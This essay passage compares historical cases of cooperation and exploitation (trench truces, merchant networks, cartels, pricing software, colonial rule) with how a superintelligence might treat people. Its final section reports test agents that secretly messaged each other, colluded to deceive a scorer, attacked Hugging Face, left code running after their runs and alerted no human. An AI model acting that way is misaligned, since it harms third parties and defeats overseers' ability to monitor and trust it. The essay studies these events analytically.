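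In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod explains the truces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between battalions of about a thousand men. On any given day, each side does better to shoot, whatever the other does, because killing enemies weakens a unit that may attack later. But both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual killing, and the same units faced each other for long periods. The soldiers also showed the other side that they could retaliate. German snipers would fire at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. A British officer wrote that his men rarely used rifle grenades, because the Germans sent back three for every one.

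Battalions swapped places with a reserve battalion about every eight days, and the men leaving told the newcomers about the local understandings. A battalion that expected to return to the same trenches had a selfish reason to pass them on.

Headquarters on both sides wanted the truces to stop. Courts martial soon ended spoken agreements, but a general in the rear couldn't tell whether a man was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of enemy wire and sent in a piece whenever headquarters wanted proof of a patrol. The British command then ordered raids on enemy trenches, which were much harder to fake because they produced prisoners or casualties. Each raid provoked another, the soldiers could no longer limit the retaliation, and the truces broke down. Axelrod notes that the command hadn't intended this and had mainly wanted to show its French allies that it was doing its part.

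The statistician Andrew Gelman, writing on the political science site Good Authority, argues that the soldiers were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire was safer even in the short run, and that commanders had to manipulate soldiers into shooting. The political scientist Joanne Gowa made the same point in 1986. If they are right, a soldier would have held his fire even on his last day at the front, so the truces are weak evidence that patience produces cooperation.

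This objection is strong for the individual soldier, who took the whole risk of firing and shared the benefit of a weaker enemy with a thousand others. But it doesn't explain why infantrymen gave treats to their own side's artillery observers and asked them not to start trouble. They had little reason to do so unless they expected the Germans to shell them in return, so fear of retaliation probably mattered too.

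Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, points out a different problem, which is that occasional attacks and reprisals didn't escalate. Two strict tit-for-tat players would have kept retaliating indefinitely. Axelrod suggests that the side that attacked first usually accepted the heavier reply without trying to match it, and that many shots missed. Accepting the reply sounds more like a forgiving rule than tit for tat.

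The soldiers' feelings also changed. Once, while British and German soldiers stood on their parapets, a salvo sent both sides back under cover but did no damage. A German then climbed onto his parapet to apologise, said he hoped nobody was hurt and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod takes the apology as real regret, since it went beyond what was needed to prevent a reprisal. When the raids began, men sought revenge because they felt they owed it to dead friends. So even if calculation started a truce, fellow-feeling may have helped keep it going, whereas an agent like the factory would have had only the calculation.

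### Merchants and price-fixers

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders shipped goods around the Mediterranean to agents who sold them and could easily have kept the proceeds. Many of the traders' letters survived in a storeroom of a synagogue in old Cairo. In work published in 1989 and 1993, the economic historian Avner Greif concluded from these letters that the traders hired one another as agents and jointly refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. Members could also cheat a known cheat without losing their own standing, which further discouraged cheating.

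In one of Greif's cases, traders heard that an agent in Jerusalem, Abun ben Zedaka, had embezzled a merchant's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation. This closely resembles Kandori's model of a community, where a bad label follows a player from partner to partner.

The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reread the evidence and argued in 2012 that the few cases Greif relied on don't show the whole group punishing a cheat. They also argued that the traders used courts and did business with outsiders. Greif defended his reading the same year. The traders could have used both courts and group punishment, since a merchant who fears a lawsuit may also fear for his reputation. But a court is an outside enforcer, so the more the traders relied on courts, the less their example shows about cooperation that sustains itself.

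Under either account an agent had selfish reasons to be honest, but shared religion and family ties may have given him other reasons. The surviving letters are also a biased sample, because a network that fell apart after a few frauds would have had less business to write about. Greif attributes this network's end to political pressure from Egypt's rulers, not to cheating.

Price cartels are a better test, because rival companies have little reason to care about each other and, where cartels are illegal, no court will enforce their agreements. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the evidence in 2006 and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and others survived for a decade or more. Cheating destroyed some, but new competitors and changes in the market were bigger problems.

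In 2011 Levenstein and Suslow published another study of international cartels, most of which had come to light through prosecutions. Cartels were less stable when their members' own finances made them more impatient, as the theory of repeated games predicts, although general interest rates made no clear difference. Cartels lasted longer if they had agreed in advance how members would compensate one another when demand shifted. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up.

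That last finding can be consistent with the folk theorem. If a threat works perfectly, nobody cheats and nobody has to carry it out. A cartel that is punishing its members has already run into trouble, perhaps because the members can't tell cheating from a fall in demand.

We can't tell from these figures how often attempts at collusion succeed, because prosecutors don't find every cartel, and companies that tried to collude and gave up after a week may have left no record. Successful collusion also comes at customers' expense, as it did with Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs.

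### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Many petrol stations in Germany began using automated pricing software in 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used this change to look for something like the collusion that Calvano and colleagues had found in simulations. In the 2020 version of their study, adoption raised profit margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with a competitor nearby.

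Where two stations competed, margins rose by about 28% if both adopted the software but didn't change if only one did. The rise began about a year after the second station adopted it, perhaps because the programs needed time to learn that undercutting was unprofitable.

The comparison with isolated stations is especially useful because software that only predicted demand better should have helped them too. But the economists couldn't observe which stations used the software. They inferred it from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. They also couldn't see the programs' rules, so a program might have learned to punish a rival, or its makers might have designed it to avoid price wars.

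In both cases the software placed no value on the nearby competitor's welfare. But people chose its objective and could override its prices, so the study is weaker evidence than the simulations of what such a program would do by itself, though better evidence that the problem can occur in a real market.

### Producers who made raiders pay first

Unlike companies in a cartel, which can usually hurt each other, farmers facing an armed caravan often can't fight back. The economist Peter Leeson, in the 2007 work that Thompson's case of payment in advance comes from, described how people in nineteenth-century West Central Africa still traded with stronger outsiders. Armed middlemen travelled inland to obtain goods such as ivory, rubber and beeswax, which they sold to Europeans on the coast. They could have robbed the villages that produced these goods, and sometimes they did.

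Leeson argues that the villagers protected themselves by keeping little on hand to steal. A middleman who wanted more had to pay in advance and come back later for the goods. Suppose a village has rubber worth 5 in store but could collect rubber worth 50 by next year in return for cloth worth 20. Robbery yields 5, while paying in advance yields 0.9 × 50 − 20 = 25 with a discount factor of 0.9.

After he had paid, the middleman also needed the villagers alive and free to work, so he had a reason to protect them from other raiders. His strength even made the loan safer, because villagers who refused to deliver would have had to face him again.

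Leeson relies largely on accounts by travellers and traders, who had more opportunity to describe caravans that returned than villages that no longer existed. Credit may also have simply given poor producers the money they needed to start work. The lending is well documented, but it is harder to establish how much was a defence against robbery.

It also protected only goods that didn't exist yet. A village could stop collecting rubber, but raiders could still capture its inhabitants and sell them. According to estimates in the SlaveVoyages database, ships carried about 5.7 million enslaved people from West Central Africa across the Atlantic, out of 12.5 million from the whole continent.

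Colonial governments later found another way around the villagers' defence. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled from 1885 to 1908, agents and soldiers held women hostage until the men brought in enough rubber. Withholding future output works well against a thief who takes what he finds and leaves, but much less well against someone who can stay and force people to work.

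### Why some rulers taxed and others expelled

In 1920s China, the warlord Feng Yuxiang taxed people heavily, but many preferred him to the bandits he suppressed. The economist Mancur Olson, who used this example, argued in 1993 that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. A stationary bandit who can keep rivals out does better by taking a regular share than by taking everything, which is the idea behind Thompson's taxing AI.

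A 2020 study by the economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra found evidence for this in eastern Congo. When the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, rose sharply in 2000, armed groups set up regular taxes at coltan mines. A later rise in the price of gold didn't have the same effect at gold mines. Coltan is bulky and easy to tax, whereas miners can hide gold. But armed groups did tax the villages where gold miners lived and spent their earnings.

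Olson's argument requires the ruler to want what the people produce. Many colonists instead wanted the land, and could bring in other people to work it. Expecting to stay for generations then strengthened their incentive to take it, for the same reason that patience made fighting attractive in McBride and Skaperdas's model.

Both kinds of outsider came to what is now Canada. The Hudson's Bay Company, which began trading there in 1670, showed restraint toward Indigenous people because it depended on them to trap animals and prepare furs, and so had little to gain from driving them away. Canada acquired the company's territory in 1870 and opened the prairies to farmers. The government took most of the land and moved First Nations onto reserves through treaties whose meaning is still disputed.

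The Cherokee in the southeastern United States had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the federal government. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. But planters wanted that land for cotton, which they could grow with enslaved workers, and prospectors had found gold there. In 1838 the army began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west. A common but disputed estimate is that 4,000 died. Trade and a good legal case did not protect the Cherokee from a stronger side that could profit by replacing them.

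The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in 1994 that settlers in the United States mostly negotiated for land while fighting was risky and they had to do it themselves. Battles became more common relative to treaties once a standing army made victory more likely and shifted the expense to taxpayers elsewhere. This fits Shulman's comparison of peace with a successful and a failed attack. It also illustrates Salib and Goldstein's point that the people who gain from a conflict aren't always the ones who bear the burden.

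In 2002, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued more broadly that Europeans tended to impose tribute and forced labour in densely populated places, where there were many people to exploit, and to settle in sparsely populated ones. Disease complicates any such comparison because it killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, including many whom their conquerors would have wanted to keep alive and tax.

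Rulers have sometimes killed people whose labor they needed. In 1904, during a war in German South West Africa, now Namibia, Governor Theodor Leutwein argued against destroying the Herero, partly because the colony needed them to work and raise cattle. General Lothar von Trotha ignored him. His troops drove the Herero into the desert, and he ordered his soldiers to shoot any Herero man they found in German territory. The German government withdrew the order after about two months, but many historians think that more than half of the Herero died in the war and the camps that followed.

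An agent that cared only about output might have sided with Leutwein, who wanted the Herero as a subject workforce. Hatred and national pride helped motivate the worst colonial violence, so in that respect it is a poor guide to what an indifferent agent would do. But even the self-interested policy of keeping the Herero as a subject workforce was far from ethical.

Conquerors also needed far more help than a superintelligence might. Most of the soldiers who took the Aztec capital with Hernán Cortés in 1521 were Indigenous allies, and settlers elsewhere relied on local people for food and guides. Conquerors also had consciences, or at least critics at home who could embarrass them. A superintelligence that could do all its own work and felt no shame would have fewer reasons for restraint than any empire had, so these cases probably understate the danger it would pose.

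### AI agents that gave up their own tasks

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to send each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research.

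Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a code, but many of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to generate the codes without breaking in. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained this way, so they worked together to deceive it. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for clues about the scorer.

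Some of the agents' experiments could help the group only if the agent running them risked failing its own task. An agent might crash the program it was supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. Or it might leave behind code that would report on the scorer after the agent's run ended. One agent noted that it would never see this report and that leaving the code would be altruistic.

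Reciprocity doesn't explain such cases well. An agent whose run is over can't be repaid for a favour or punished for refusing one, as in the last round of a repeated game. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents offering their expertise in exchange for help elsewhere, but Wijk and colleagues found that explicit trades made up only a tiny share of the messages. In one such trade, two agents agreed to watch over each other's modified files. The investigators noticed no free-riding, even though agents could have used the shared discoveries without contributing anything.

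Self-interest explains much better why agents joined the group, which gave them information and help they couldn't have obtained alone. An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or something similar. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

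Many of the agents also had little to lose. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. Some agents also believed that just seeing the generated code would disqualify them.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and by giving that up it can raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It loses 0.01 expected passes, and the others gain 3 in total. The sacrifice is worthwhile to the agent if it values each of their passes more than 1/300 as much as its own. Such a sacrifice would be evidence of some concern for others, or of something with the same effect, but the concern could be extremely slight.

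An agent that apparently still had something to lose was more careful. It had invented the method of reporting on the scorer, but it deleted its own version minutes before submitting its answer because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the small benefit.

Other agents gave in to pressure. One promised to run an experiment that would probably end its chances, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the results would "save hundreds". It seems to have gone ahead after considering fairness, the total benefit and its own poor prospects. A different agent hesitated to waste its very large remaining budget, but others persuaded it too, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

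Several explanations fit this behaviour. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents carried over habits from training in which they were supposed to work together. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin offers three hypotheses: training to be agreeable made the agents easy to persuade, they imitated self-sacrifice in human writing, or their training had rewarded them for a group's success. An agent may also have counted the success of another copy of the same model as its own, in which case giving up its task would serve its goal.

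The published evidence does not show which of these is right. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and they found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what caused its choice.

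The agents cooperated with one another at Hugging Face's expense, whatever their motives. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular steps for ethical reasons, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

An experiment could narrow down the motive by giving copies of the same model a good chance of passing alone, then asking them to give up that chance to help the others. If they agreed only when another agent gave the order, obedience would be the likelier explanation. If they agreed more often when they could help more agents, no matter who asked, they would seem to value the others' success. The experimenters could then replace the copies with unrelated models to see whether the agents valued their success too.
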